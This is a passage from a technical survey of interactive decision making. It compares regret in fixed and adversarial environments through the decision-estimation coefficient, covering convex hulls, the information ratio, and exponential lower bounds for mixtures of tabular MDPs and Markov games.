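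If the convexified DEC is C/γ, the best η gives regret of at most 8√(CT ln(|Π|/δ)). For ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 1%, this bound is about 66,500. Exp3's bound is about 6,800, but it applies only to expected regret.

The bound also applies in a fixed environment, since an adversary may repeat one model. For N arms, it improves on E2D's basic guarantee, of order N√(T log T), by about a factor of √N. The improvement comes from replacing ln|ℳ|, the term for identifying the model, with ln|Π|, the term for identifying a decision. If the model class is already convex, using its hull does not increase the bound. *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses exploration by optimisation in this way to prove an upper bound for a fixed environment with contexts and a convex model class.

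### The lower bound

For the lower bound, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues first prove a stronger result for fixed environments and apply it to the class co(ℳ). For any algorithm, this gives a mixture on which the algorithm does badly. The adversary then draws a fresh model from that mixture every round. The result is that every algorithm faces some oblivious adversary for which

E[Reg] + √E[Reg₊²] ≥ c · max over γ of dec_γ(co(ℳ)) · T − O(√T),

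where c is a constant and Reg₊ is the regret, or zero if the regret is negative. As in the fixed environment, γ is at least of order √T and the DEC is localised, which limits how far the opponent's best decision may beat the reference model's. The last term allows for chance differences between the models that the adversary draws and their average.

The left side includes the root mean square of the regret as well as its mean. An algorithm with no regret in 99% of runs and regret T in the other 1% has an expected regret of 0.01T but a root mean square of 0.1T. The theorem therefore does not rule out an algorithm with low average regret and very large regret in rare runs. It does show that ExO⁺ is close to optimal among algorithms that avoid such runs. With δ = 1/T², both terms on the left are within logarithmic factors of ExO⁺'s upper bound, so the only possible improvements are to localisation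 and the factor ln|Π|.

Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, attribute the remaining gap to the difficulty of estimating a good decision from the data. The DEC measures only how hard it is to explore, so they add a second quantity, the *fractional covering number*, to measure how hard it is to estimate. With both quantities, they close the gap up to polynomial factors for convex model classes in a fixed environment.

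### Which classes are learnable

Like the DEC in a fixed environment, the convexified DEC determines whether regret of order T^p is possible for some p < 1. Suppose that Π is finite and that ℳ contains a model under which all decisions have the same mean reward. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues prove that

- if dec_γ(co(ℳ)) falls at least as fast as some positive power of 1/γ, some algorithm achieves such regret against every adversary;
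- if it falls more slowly than every positive power of 1/γ, no algorithm does.

The first part follows from the upper bound. If the convexified DEC is at most γ^(−ρ), the bound is T/γ^ρ + γ ln|Π|, up to constants and logarithms. Setting γ = T^(1/(1+ρ)) makes both terms of order T^(1/(1+ρ)), ignoring the factor ln|Π|. The regret bound is then of order √T for ρ = 1, T^(2/3) for ρ = 1/2 and T^0.91 for ρ = 0.1.

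The second part uses a variant of the lower bound with E[Reg] + √(T · E[Reg]) on the left. This variant needs no assumption about rare but very large regret, because regret cannot exceed T. If the DEC falls more slowly than any negative power of γ, then for any ρ > 0, its value at γ = T is larger than T^(−ρ) once T is large enough. The left side is then at least of order T^(1−ρ), so the expected regret is at least of order T^(1−2ρ), up to logarithms.

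The model with equal rewards makes localisation unnecessary. Mixing any model with it, with weight ε on the original and 1 − ε on the equal-rewards model, multiplies every margin by ε and so brings the mixture within the permitted range. The mixture stays in the hull, and at γ = T this step introduces only a logarithmic factor.

For a fixed finite Π, the first case always applies, because the DEC is at most |Π|/γ. The theorem is informative when Π grows with T, which is allowed as long as ln|Π| grows more slowly than T^q for some q < 1. For example, a learner can replace an infinite set of arms with a grid that gets finer as T grows. Even if the grid has T^10 points, ln|Π| is only 10 ln T.

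This works only if some grid point is nearly as good as the best arm. Hanneke and Wang point out that the upper bound is vacuous for general infinite sets of arms. Their own criterion, the generalized maximin volume of the hull, covers those sets, but only for bandits. The convexified DEC gives rates and also covers problems with richer observations, such as trajectories.

### Reading the ratio of the two coefficients

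Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues write that the price of adversarial outcomes can be as large as dec_γ(co(ℳ)) / dec_γ(ℳ). This is a ratio of DECs, not of regrets. Suppose the DEC is C₁/γ on the class and C₂/γ on its hull. Ignoring logarithms and estimation terms, regret is about √(C₁T) in a fixed environment and √(C₂T) against an adversary, so the regret ratio is √(C₂/C₁), the square root of the DEC ratio.

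The DEC ratio is a ratio of learning times. Average regret per round is √(C/T), which falls to a target ε after C/ε² rounds. With C₁ = 10, C₂ = 1,000 and a target of 0.1, the learner needs 1,000 rounds in a fixed environment and 100,000 against an adversary, which is 100 times as many. Over the same number of rounds, regret is 10 times as large against the adversary.

If the two coefficients fall at different rates as γ grows, their ratio depends on γ, and no single value of γ gives the right comparison. Suppose the DEC is 1/γ on the class and 1/√γ on the hull. Regret is of order γ at the point where T · dec_γ = γ. Over a million rounds, that point is γ = 1,000 for the class and γ = 10,000 for the hull, so the regret ratio is 10. The DEC ratio is 32 at γ = 1,000 and 100 at γ = 10,000.

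The square-root rule also assumes that √(C₁T) is the true regret in a fixed environment, which is false for the class of models A and B. The DEC is about 0.23/γ on this class and at most 2/γ on its hull, so the ratio of the hull's DEC to the class's is less than 9 for large γ. But regret stays bounded in a fixed environment and grows like √T against an adversary, so the ratio of the true regrets grows without bound as T increases.

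The comparison is also between two extremes, because the adversary may change every part of the model. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025) point out in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* that earlier work on the DEC gives only pessimistic bounds when the rewards change but the dynamics stay fixed.

### Convex classes and half-full ones

When a class equals its hull, the two DECs are the same and the ratio is 1. Finite-armed and linear bandits are closed under mixing, as noted earlier, and so are convex bandits:

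- **Finitely many arms.** The DEC is at most N/γ, and ExO⁺ has regret of order √(NT log N).
- **Linear bandits.** In d dimensions, the DEC is at most d/(4γ), and for some sets of arms at least d/(12γ). The upper bound on regret is of order √(dT ln|Π|). On a fine grid, ln|Π| is of order d, up to logarithms, which gives d√T, the best possible rate even in a fixed environment.
- **Convex bandits.** These are problems with convex losses, or equivalently concave rewards, and an average of concave functions is concave. The DEC is at most of order d⁴/γ, up to logarithms, which gives regret of order d²√(T ln|Π|).

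A class of reward functions can fail to be convex even if each function in it looks as simple as a concave one. On an interval, the average of two concave functions is concave, so it can't have two separate peaks. The average of two single-peaked functions can have two, so the class of single-peaked functions isn't convex.

The half-interval class has a DEC of 0, and its convex hull has a DEC of 1/2, so the ratio between them is not finite. But its set of arms is infinite, and the theorems of Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues assume a finite one. A finite version of the class behaves in much the same way. It has N arms, with N even, and contains every function that equals 1 on exactly half of them and 0 on the rest. The DEC on this class is again 0 for every γ of at least 1/2, by the same argument.

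On the hull, let the reference model be the average of all functions in the class, so every arm has mean 1/2. The opponent picks an arm s uniformly at random and averages only the functions that equal 1 at s. This gives s a mean of 1 and every other arm a mean just below 1/2. Whatever the learner does, its expected regret in the game is exactly 1/2. It learns almost nothing unless it happens to pull s, which has probability 1/N. For N of at least 20, this gives

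dec_γ(co(ℳ)) ≥ 1/2 − 0.6γ/N.

With a million arms, the DEC on the hull is still at least 0.44 at γ = 100,000. In a fixed environment, trying arms at random until one gives a reward has expected regret of at most 1. Against the mixing adversary, a learner has at most a 10% chance of pulling s within 100,000 rounds, and it loses at least 1/2 per round on average until it does. Its expected regret over those rounds is therefore at least 45,000.

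The table summarises these classes, up to constants and logarithms in the first three rows. For concave rewards, it gives only upper bounds.

| Class | DEC on the class | DEC on the hull | Regret, fixed environment | Regret, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N arms, any rewards | N/γ | N/γ | √(NT) | √(NT) |
| Linear rewards, d dimensions | d/γ | d/γ | d√T | d√T |
| Concave rewards, d dimensions | d⁴/γ | d⁴/γ | d^2.5 · √T | d^2.5 · √T |
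| Reward 1 on half of N arms | 0 for γ ≥ 1/2 | at least 1/2 − 0.6γ/N | at most 1 | about T/2 while T is far below N |
| Reward 1 on half of [0, 1] | 0 for γ ≥ 1/2 | 1/2 | at most 1 | T/2 |

Tabular MDPs are among the half-full classes because their DEC is polynomial in the problem size for the class itself but exponential for its convex hull.

### The information ratio

Before the DEC, the main general measure of how well a learner can trade reward for information was Russo and Van Roy's *information ratio*. This Bayesian quantity uses a prior distribution over environments and divides the square of the learner's expected regret in a round by the information the learner gains about the best decision. A small ratio means the learner has large regret only when it also learns a lot.

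Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the information instead of dividing by it. Let μ be a joint distribution over a model M and a decision π*. The *parameterised information ratio* is

inf_γ(ℳ) = max over μ, min over p, of [ expected f(M, π*) − f(M, π) − γ · expected D²(posterior of π*, prior of π*) ].

Here "inf" stands for information. The posterior is what the learner believes about π* after it plays π and observes z. A bound on the original ratio implies one on this variant, because if squared regret is at most Ψ times the information I, then regret is at most √(ΨI), which is at most γI + Ψ/(4γ). The converse may fail, because the variant lets the learner choose a different p for each γ, while a bound on the ratio requires a single p for all γ.

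The variant is equivalent to the convexified DEC up to a constant factor in γ:

inf_γ(ℳ) ≤ dec_γ(co(ℳ)) ≤ inf_{γ/4}(ℳ).

The proof uses a symmetry of information. On average, an observation changes beliefs about π* by as much as knowing π* would change the predicted distribution of the observation. The information ratio contains the first quantity, and the second is a distance between distributions of observations, as in the DEC. Conditioning on π* averages over all models compatible with it, so the predicted distribution generally comes from a mixture of models, which is why the convex hull appears on one side of the equivalence although the other side involves only ℳ.

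Because of the same averaging, the information ratio doesn't show the gap between the two settings. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues prove that inf_γ(ℳ) = inf_γ(co(ℳ)) for every γ. If a prior puts weight on a mixed model, replacing that model with a random draw from its components doesn't change the joint distribution of π, π* and z. Expected regret and the posterior of π* therefore stay the same, so a prior on the hull never gives a larger value than some prior on the class.

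In the half-interval class, the prior can draw the secret arm s uniformly, set π* = s, and toss a fair coin to choose between the two functions whose only common good arm is s. This prior uses only models from the class. Any arm the learner pulls has expected reward 1/2 and reveals nothing about s, so the value is 1/2 for every γ, the same as the convexified DEC.

Yet each function in the prior is easy to learn in a fixed environment, where a single reward of 1 is enough and the learner doesn't need to find s. The information ratio doesn't reflect this, because it measures only information about π*. The DEC measures information about the model, which is useful when the model stays fixed. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues state their results in terms of the DEC for this reason, and leave open whether some form of the information ratio could describe both settings.

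The equivalence has nevertheless led to other algorithms. Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, drop the prior and compute a new "algorithmic belief" in each round by optimisation. The learner starts the next round from the posterior of this belief, so it uses Bayes' rule without assuming that any prior is correct. For multi-armed bandits, they report strong empirical performance in fixed, adversarial and drifting environments. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) cautions that, in the general method, the belief may be even harder to compute than an exact posterior, and that robustness to an adversary may make the learner slower to exploit easy problems.

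## Tabular Markov decision processes: an exponential gap

A fixed tabular MDP can be learned in a polynomial number of episodes, but a mixture of tabular MDPs can take exponentially many. A mixture of L MDPs is enough to make the learner guess an unknown sequence of L actions all at once, even though it could learn the sequence one action at a time from any of the MDPs alone.

### Mixtures of MDPs are latent MDPs

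A mixture of MDPs is a latent MDP, because the learner never sees which MDP the adversary drew. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines a latent MDP by L MDPs, called *contexts*, that have the same states and actions, and L weights that add up to 1. One application the paper mentions is medical treatment, where the doctor never directly observes which of several conditions a patient has, and the condition stays the same throughout the treatment. The convex hull of the class of tabular MDPs is the set of all latent MDPs with any finite number of contexts.

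A latent MDP differs from an MDP with averaged probabilities. Suppose there is one state, two steps and two actions. In context X the left action gives a reward of 1/2 and the right action gives 0, in context Y the rewards are swapped, and each context has weight 1/2. At either step, each action gives 1/4 on average, so every Markov policy has an expected reward of 1/2 per episode. A policy with memory can try the left action first, which reveals the context, and then play the rewarded action, for an expected reward of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. In an MDP with averaged rewards, the first reward would not help predict the second, so memory would be useless.

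The advantage of memory is limited if there are few contexts. Kwon and colleagues note that with L contexts, the best Markov policy earns at least 1/L of what the best history-dependent policy earns. One of the contexts contributes at least 1/L of the history-dependent policy's reward, and a Markov policy that is optimal for that context earns at least as much in it. In the construction below, memory has no value because the best policy plays a fixed sequence of actions.

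### A secret code

The construction comes from Kwon and colleagues, and Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues use it to bound the convexified DEC. The code is a sequence of L actions, so there are A^L possible codes. There are L live states, one for each step, and a dead state that the learner can't leave. This requires L + 1 states and L steps, so L can be at most S − 1 and at most H. The learner starts in the first live state, and L MDPs determine what happens next:

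- **MDP 1** moves the learner to the next live state if its action matches the code at that step, and to the dead state otherwise.
- **MDP j**, for j from 2 to L, lets the learner continue whatever it does before step j − 1. At step j − 1 it does the opposite of MDP 1: the correct action leads to the dead state and every other action leads onward. After that step it has the same transitions as MDP 1.

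The only reward comes at step L. It is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, in both the dead and live states. The exception is MDP 1, where the reward is 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ if the learner is still alive and plays the correct last action. In each episode, the adversary draws one of the L MDPs uniformly at random.

With L = 2, the learner's first action is either correct or wrong. If it is correct, the learner continues in MDP 1 and goes to the dead state in MDP 2. If it is wrong, the learner goes to the dead state in MDP 1 and continues in MDP 2. The learner therefore survives with probability 1/2 in both cases, so it cannot infer anything about the first action of the code from whether it survives.

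With L = 3, there are four cases to check for the first two actions:

| First two actions | Fatal at step 1 | Fatal at step 2 | Learner reaches step 3 alive in |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, correct | MDP 2 | MDP 3 | MDP 1 |
| correct, wrong | MDP 2 | MDP 1 | MDP 3 |
| wrong, correct | MDP 1 | MDP 3 | MDP 2 |
| wrong, wrong | MDP 1 | MDP 2 | MDP 3 |

In every row, exactly one MDP is fatal at step 1 and exactly one of the remaining two is fatal at step 2. Whatever the learner does, it survives the first step with probability 2/3 and, if it does, survives the second with probability 1/2. It is in MDP 1 at the end only if both actions were correct.

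The same pattern holds for any L. Suppose that just before step h the learner could still be alive in exactly one of MDPs 1 to h, and in all of MDPs h + 1 to L. At step h, that one MDP has the transitions of MDP 1, so it is fatal if the action is wrong. MDP h + 1 is fatal if the action is correct, and the others are harmless. Exactly one MDP therefore drops out, which leaves exactly one of MDPs 1 to h + 1. The assumption is true before step 1, so by induction it is true before every step.

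The learner thus reaches step L alive in one episode out of L, and the probabilities of the states it visits are the same for every code and policy. The code affects only the last reward, and only when all L actions are correct. A learner that gets nine out of ten actions right therefore sees the same distribution of trajectories as one that gets none right.

In their appendix, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues reverse MDP j at step j instead of step j − 1, which appears to be a slip. With that timing, MDP 1 would be fatal after a wrong first action but no MDP would be fatal after a correct one, so deaths at step 1 would reveal the first action of the code. The original construction by Kwon and colleagues has the reversals at the right steps.

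### Why each MDP is easy on its own

If the adversary played MDP 1 in every episode, the learner would face an ordinary combination lock. Each death would rule out one action, so the learner would know all but the last action of the code after at most (A − 1)(L − 1) deaths. That is 9 deaths for 2 actions and a code of length 10, and 57 for 4 actions and a code of length 20. The last action affects only a noisy reward, and the learner can find it by comparing the average rewards of the A actions.

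If the adversary played any other MDP throughout, the final reward would have mean 1/2 under every policy, so regret would be zero.

A death in the mixture has two possible explanations, which the weights make equally likely. Either the learner took a wrong action in an MDP that punishes wrong actions, or it took the correct action in the one MDP that punishes correct actions at that step. The adversary used the same method in the half-interval class, where mixing two functions meant that a reward of 1 was no longer evidence about the arm.

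### The DEC of the hull

Applying the earlier hard-family lemma to this construction gives a lower bound on the convexified DEC. The family contains one latent MDP for each of the N = A^L codes. The reference model M̄ is itself a tabular MDP, and it imitates what the learner sees with a wrong code. At step h, M̄ sends a live learner to the next live state with probability (L − h)/(L − h + 1) and to the dead state otherwise, regardless of the action. Its final reward is a fair coin toss. As in the half-interval example, only the opponent's model has to be a mixture.

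The lemma requires a bound on regret and a bound on information:

1. **Regret.** A policy that plays the whole code has mean reward 1/2 + Δ/L, because the bonus Δ is available only in MDP 1, which the adversary draws with probability 1/L. Every other deterministic policy has mean reward 1/2. Missing the code therefore adds Δ/L to the regret.
2. **Information.** A policy that doesn't play the code produces exactly the same distribution of trajectories as under M̄, so D² is 0. For the policy that plays the code, the distributions differ only when the learner is alive at step L, which has probability 1/L. In that case the final reward has probability 1/2 + Δ instead of 1/2, and the squared Hellinger distance between these two coins is at most 3Δ². Hence D² is at most 3Δ²/L.

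A deterministic policy can match only one code, so the conditions of the lemma hold with α = Δ/L, β = 3Δ²/L and δ = 0. The lemma gives

dec_γ(co(ℳ)) ≥ Δ/(2L) − 3γΔ²/(LN).

The best choice is Δ = N/(12γ). The first term is then N/(24Lγ) and the second is half as large, so

dec_γ(co(ℳ)) ≥ A^L / (48Lγ).

Since Δ can be at most 1/2, this holds for γ ≥ A^L/6. For smaller γ, setting Δ = 1/2 shows that the DEC is at least 1/(8L).

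Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues give a bound of A^L/(24γ), which is 2L times as large. They calculate the information as if the learner saw only the final reward, whose mean shifts by Δ/L, and so get 3Δ²/L² instead of 3Δ²/L. But the learner also sees whether it is alive, so it can ignore the rewards in the dead state, which are pure noise. Each episode therefore gives it L times as much information. The last step of their calculation also omits a factor of 2. Neither correction affects the conclusion, because 2L is tiny compared with A^L when the code is long.

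Localisation doesn't weaken the bound much either. The code policy beats everything under M̄ by only Δ/L, so the whole family stays in the permitted range for large enough γ. With γ of order √(A^L T/L), the general lower bound for adversaries gives a bound of √(A^L T/L), up to logarithms, once T is at least of order L · A^L. As before, the bound is on the expected regret plus its root mean square.

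### How large the gap is

The table uses the smallest MDP that can hold the code, with S = L + 1 states and horizon H = L. For fixed MDPs, it uses the upper bound of 26H²SA/γ on the DEC from the posterior sampling proof.

| | A = 2, L = 10 | A = 4, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of codes, A^L | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| DEC of the hull, lower bound | 2.1/γ | 1.1 × 10^9/γ |
| Holds for γ of at least | 171 | 1.8 × 10^11 |
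| DEC of the class, upper bound | 57,200/γ | 873,600/γ |
| Episodes before the learner first completes the code, on average | at least 5,125 | at least 1.1 × 10^13 |

In the first column, the lower bound for mixtures is far below the upper bound for fixed MDPs, so these numbers don't prove a gap. A code with 1,024 possibilities isn't hard to guess, and other fixed MDPs of this size may be harder to learn. With two actions to choose from, the lower bound for mixtures exceeds the upper bound for fixed MDPs only when the code is at least 32 actions long, while with four to choose from, a code of 14 actions is enough. In the second column, the DEC of the hull is at least 1,300 times the DEC of the class, and each further action in the code multiplies the lower bound by nearly 4.

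The last row comes from counting the tests the learner needs. The learner tests at most one code per episode, and only if it reaches the end alive, which happens once in L episodes. Until it tests the right code, its rewards are fair coin tosses whatever the code is, so the best it can do is avoid repeating codes. If the code is uniformly random, the learner needs at least (A^L + 1)/2 tests on average, and therefore at least L(A^L + 1)/2 episodes.

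With Δ = 1/2, each episode without the code adds 1/(2L) to the expected regret, or 0.025 for L = 20. In the second column, average regret against this adversary is still about 0.019 after 10 trillion episodes. For a fixed MDP of the same size, average regret at the optimal rate of √(HSAT) falls below 0.01 after about 17 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The number of models does not explain why the mixture is hard, because the estimation error in E2D's regret bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. For the A^L codes, the logarithm is L ln A, which is 6.9 in the first column and 27.7 in the second. Counting all L MDPs for every code raises these figures only to 9.2 and 30.7. For a fixed MDP from the construction, E2D's regret bound multiplies this logarithm by a polynomial DEC, so the bound is polynomial.

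For a fixed mixture the logarithm is just as small, but the DEC is exponential. The learner can predict its observations almost perfectly by treating the final reward as a fair coin toss, which is correct for every policy it is likely to try. But these predictions don't help it find the one policy for which they are wrong.

### Two states are enough

The live states in the construction are used only to count the steps. If transition probabilities can depend on the step, as in the tabular MDPs considered here, one live state is enough for all steps. The MDP then needs only two states, and the code can be as long as the episode, so the exponent is H instead of the smaller of S − 1 and H. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, point out that Kwon and colleagues' construction adapts easily to this case and gives a stronger lower bound.

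When the number of contexts is small, extra states can make the code harder in a different way. Kwon and colleagues replace each live state with a tree of states. The learner walks down the tree and takes an action at one of its leaves, so a single position in the code has about SA/L possible values instead of A. Their theorem says that finding a policy within ε of the best can take on the order of

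(SA/L)^L / ε²

episodes. With 100 states, 2 actions and 3 contexts, (SA/L)^L is about 296,000, whereas a plain code of three actions would have only 8 possibilities. The trees lengthen the episode only by a factor logarithmic in the number of states.

The exponent in this bound is the number of contexts, and Kwon and colleagues stress that the bound doesn't imply an exponential dependence on H when that number is fixed. But an adversary who may play any tabular MDP can choose as many contexts as the episode has steps.

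### Random labels instead of a code

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, had already proved an exponential lower bound with a different mixture, which also starts from a combination lock. Each step has two states, labelled 0 and 1, one good and one bad. A hidden string x of H bits determines the right actions. In the good state at step h, the learner has to play x_h if the label is 0 and the opposite action if the label is 1 to reach the next good state. After a wrong action, it stays in bad states until the end, which makes the final reward slightly less likely.

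The adversary keeps x fixed but tosses a fair coin for each step of each episode to decide which label is the good one. The labels the learner sees are then random bits that carry no information about its actions, so it again learns only from the final reward. The best policy is the same in every episode, because the right action depends only on x and the label.

Tian and colleagues show that any algorithm for these MDPs would also solve a bandit with 2^H arms, one for each string. The bandit learner invents a random string of labels y and shows the algorithm the corresponding states. If the algorithm answers with the actions a, the learner pulls the arm whose string differs from a exactly where y is 1, then passes on the arm's reward as the final reward. To the algorithm, this looks exactly like the sequence of MDPs. The lower bound for bandits, of order √(NT) for N arms, therefore carries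 over with N = 2^H, and every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order

min(√(2^H · T), T).

With 30 steps, regret can therefore grow linearly for on the order of a billion episodes. These MDPs have two states per step and two actions, so HSA is 120. If regret grows as √(HSAT), a learner in a fixed environment would need about 12,000 episodes to bring average regret below 0.1.

This bound is for expected regret, without the root-mean-square term in the general theorem, and it avoids the factor of L that the secret code loses. But the adversary mixes 2^H MDPs, one for each string of labels, while the secret code uses only L. The smaller number matters when the adversary is another player with a limited set of strategies.

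### Opponents with few policies

In a Markov game, two players act at each step, and the next state and the rewards depend on both actions. If the opponent follows a fixed Markov policy, the learner faces an ordinary MDP. That MDP changes when the opponent switches policies between episodes, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

Tian and colleagues transfer their lower bound to games in which the learner doesn't see the opponent's actions. They give the opponent four actions in each state, which is enough to produce every transition in their MDPs. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still cites this result as the reason for measuring the learner against a weaker benchmark than the best fixed policy.

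Liu, Wang and Jin prove that the problem remains exponentially hard if the learner sees every action of the opponent and the opponent has only a few policies. They show that a Markov game can simulate any latent MDP with binary rewards, using one opponent policy per context:

1. Before the episode, the opponent secretly draws a context with the probabilities of the latent MDP.
2. At odd steps, only the learner's action matters. If it plays a in state s, the game moves to a new state that records the pair (s, a).
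3. At even steps, only the opponent's action matters. It names a next state and a reward, which it draws from the probabilities of the secret context for the pair (s, a). The game then moves to that state and pays that reward.

Each of the opponent's policies is Markov, because the current state records the pair (s, a). Seeing the opponent's actions doesn't help the learner, because they are just the next state and reward, which it would see anyway. The rules of the game are trivial and can be common knowledge, so the learner is uncertain only about the opponent's policy.

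A latent MDP with S states, A actions and H steps becomes a game with SA + S states and 2H steps. The learner has A actions and the opponent has 2S actions. For example, the secret code with L = 10 and A = 2 becomes a game with 33 states and 20 steps against an opponent with 22 actions and ten policies.

Together with the secret code, the simulation implies that an opponent who picks uniformly at random from H Markov policies can force regret of order min(T, 2^H)/H. A single policy is enough if it can depend on the history of the episode. Liu, Wang and Jin show that an opponent with memory can simulate any partially observable MDP, in which the learner sees only a signal of the state. The opponent's policy is fixed, but it depends on earlier steps, so the environment is no longer an MDP with the states the learner sees.

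The lower bounds compare as follows, up to constants:

| Source | Environment | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Latent MDP with L contexts | (SA/L)^L/ε² episodes for a policy within ε of the best |
| Tian and colleagues | Adversarial MDPs with two states per step and two actions | regret min(√(2^H T), T) |
| Liu, Wang and Jin | Game with visible actions, opponent with H Markov policies | regret min(T, 2^H)/H |
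| Liu, Wang and Jin | Game of constant size with visible actions, opponent with one history-dependent policy | regret min(T, 2^H) |

In all four cases, the learner could have unlimited computing power and would still need exponentially many episodes.

### When latent MDPs become learnable

The secret code works because the learner can't tell which context it was in, even after the episode. Kwon and colleagues show that this is the crucial difficulty. If the learner finds out the context at the end of each episode, it can keep separate statistics for each MDP, and its regret is at most of order

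HS√(LAHT)

up to logarithms, for rewards of up to 1 per step. This is polynomial in everything, including the number of contexts. In the secret-code example, a learner that died at step 1 and then heard that it had been in MDP 1 would know that its first action was wrong.

The guarantee concerns the number of episodes, not computing time. Finding the exact optimal policy of a latent MDP is PSPACE-hard even when all probabilities are known, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Kwon and colleagues therefore assume that the learner can use a planning method, and they measure the learner's regret against what that method could achieve with the true model.

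Without help, the learner may still be able to infer the context from the trajectory. Kwon and colleagues prove the same regret bound when the learner starts with a rough estimate of each context and the contexts are *separated*, meaning that for every state and action, the distributions of the next state and reward in any two contexts differ by at least δ in total absolute difference. Every step then provides some evidence about the context, and an episode of order 1/δ⁴ steps, times logarithmic factors, is long enough to identify it. The factor 1/δ⁴ is 16 for δ = 0.5 and 10,000 for δ = 0.1.

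The secret code violates separation as badly as possible. MDPs 3 to L are identical at the first step, and MDPs 1 and 2 have the same transitions from the second step onward.

The need for a rough initial estimate restricts Kwon and colleagues' algorithm. In an experiment with 7 contexts, 15 states, 3 actions and 30 steps, it did as well from a good starting estimate as with the true contexts revealed, but from a random start it could settle on a wrong model and a suboptimal policy.

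They can remove this requirement by adding two more conditions. First, a known exploration policy must reach every state near the end of an episode with some minimum probability in every context. Second, in each state, no context's predictions for short sequences of actions and outcomes may be a weighted combination of the other contexts' predictions. The learner can then estimate these predictions from short trajectories, group longer trajectories by context and build a first model of each MDP.

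This second condition also excludes the hard cases, where the sequences may need to be as long as the number of contexts. The condition is demanding in practice too. With only 3 contexts, 7 states and 2 actions, the method used a million short episodes and 5,000 longer ones, and failed when the separation was below 0.2.

The remaining option is to accept an exponential dependence on the number of contexts, which may be tolerable for two or three contexts. When transitions and rewards in each context are deterministic, an algorithm by Kwon and colleagues finds the optimal policy within about H(SA)^L episodes, up to a factor that depends only on L. If the same action in the same situation can have two different outcomes, the contexts must disagree there, so each outcome rules out at least one context. This can happen at most L − 1 times in an episode, so the number of situations the learner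 has to explore grows with (SA)^L rather than A^H.

Whether a similar bound holds for random transitions was an open question in 2021. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) shows that one does for a constant number of contexts. The paper assumes bounded rewards with finitely many values and episodes longer than twice the number of contexts, but it doesn't require the contexts to be separated. It lets the learner use history-dependent policies and compares the learner with the best such policy.

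All these positive results assume that nature draws the context independently in each episode with the same weights. They therefore cover fixed environments in the convex hull, but not an adversary that chooses the order in which the same few MDPs appear.

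## Rewards, transitions, feedback and benchmark: where the exponential comes from

The exponential lower bounds for tabular MDPs assume that the adversary changes the transition probabilities between episodes, that the learner sees only its own trajectories, and that the benchmark is the best fixed Markov policy. Regret becomes polynomial if the transitions stay fixed, or if the learner sees each episode's transitions afterwards. Hiding the rewards makes regret only polynomially worse. A stronger benchmark that includes policies with memory can make regret exponential even under full feedback.

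The bounds below allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so an episode of H steps can earn up to H. Dividing the bounds by H gives those for a total reward of at most 1. S is the number of states at each step.

### Adversarial rewards with fixed transitions

If the adversary changes the rewards in every episode but the transition probabilities stay fixed, a Markov policy's total reward over T episodes is T times its reward in a single MDP with the same transitions and the average of the reward functions. For Markov policies, a mixture of these models is therefore equivalent to a single MDP.

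Algorithms for this setting mostly work with *occupancy measures*, the probabilities q_h(s, a) that a policy is in state s at step h and takes action a there. Jin and Luo's algorithm uses the same probabilities, because a policy's expected reward is linear in them. When the transitions are fixed, the possible occupancy measures also form a fixed convex set, described by the equations

Σₐ q_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a) · P_h(s′ | s, a).

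The left side is the probability of taking some action in s′, and the right side is the probability of arriving there. Any nonnegative numbers q_h(s, a) that satisfy these equations and place all first-step probability on the initial state are the state-action probabilities of some Markov policy. At step h, that policy takes action a in state s with probability q_h(s, a)/Σ_b q_h(s, b).

The learner can therefore search this set directly. After each episode it shifts q towards higher estimated rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the previous q. Zimin and Neu (2013) showed that if the learner knows the transitions, this gives regret of order H√(SAT) under bandit feedback, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

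If the transitions are fixed but unknown, the learner also has to estimate the set of occupancy measures it searches. UOB-REPS, which Chi Jin and colleagues published in 2020, optimises over the occupancy measures of all transitions that fit the data. It estimates a loss by dividing the observed loss by the highest probability of visiting that state and action under any of these transitions. Its regret is of order H²S√(AT), which is √(HS) times the best known lower bound.

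Zhang (2026), in *B²OMD*, traces the excess to how the analysis measures transition errors. The analysis multiplies the total error in the next-state distribution by H, the largest possible future reward. After N visits to a state-action pair, this total error is of order √(S/N), whereas the error in the average of any one fixed function of the next state is only of order 1/√N.

Two papers from November 2026 removed the excess. Zhang adds a correction to the loss estimates that reduces the error to a squared Hellinger distance. This shrinks like S/N, so its sum over all episodes no longer grows like √T. To compute the correction, the learner has to keep the same policy for a block of episodes. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) estimates the effect of the transition errors from the observed trajectories and adds it to the losses,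 so the optimisation accounts for these errors. Its algorithm estimates each transition probability only once, after a set number of observations.

Both algorithms have regret of order √(H³SAT), up to logarithms and terms that don't grow with T. Zhang's bound holds in expectation, and Li and Tsuchiya's with high probability. The lower bound for fixed MDPs is also of order √(H³SAT), so an adversary who controls only the rewards adds at most logarithmic factors to minimax regret over long runs. Zhang also notes that the lower bound holds even if the learner sees every reward, because the hard MDPs all have the same rewards and differ only in their transitions.

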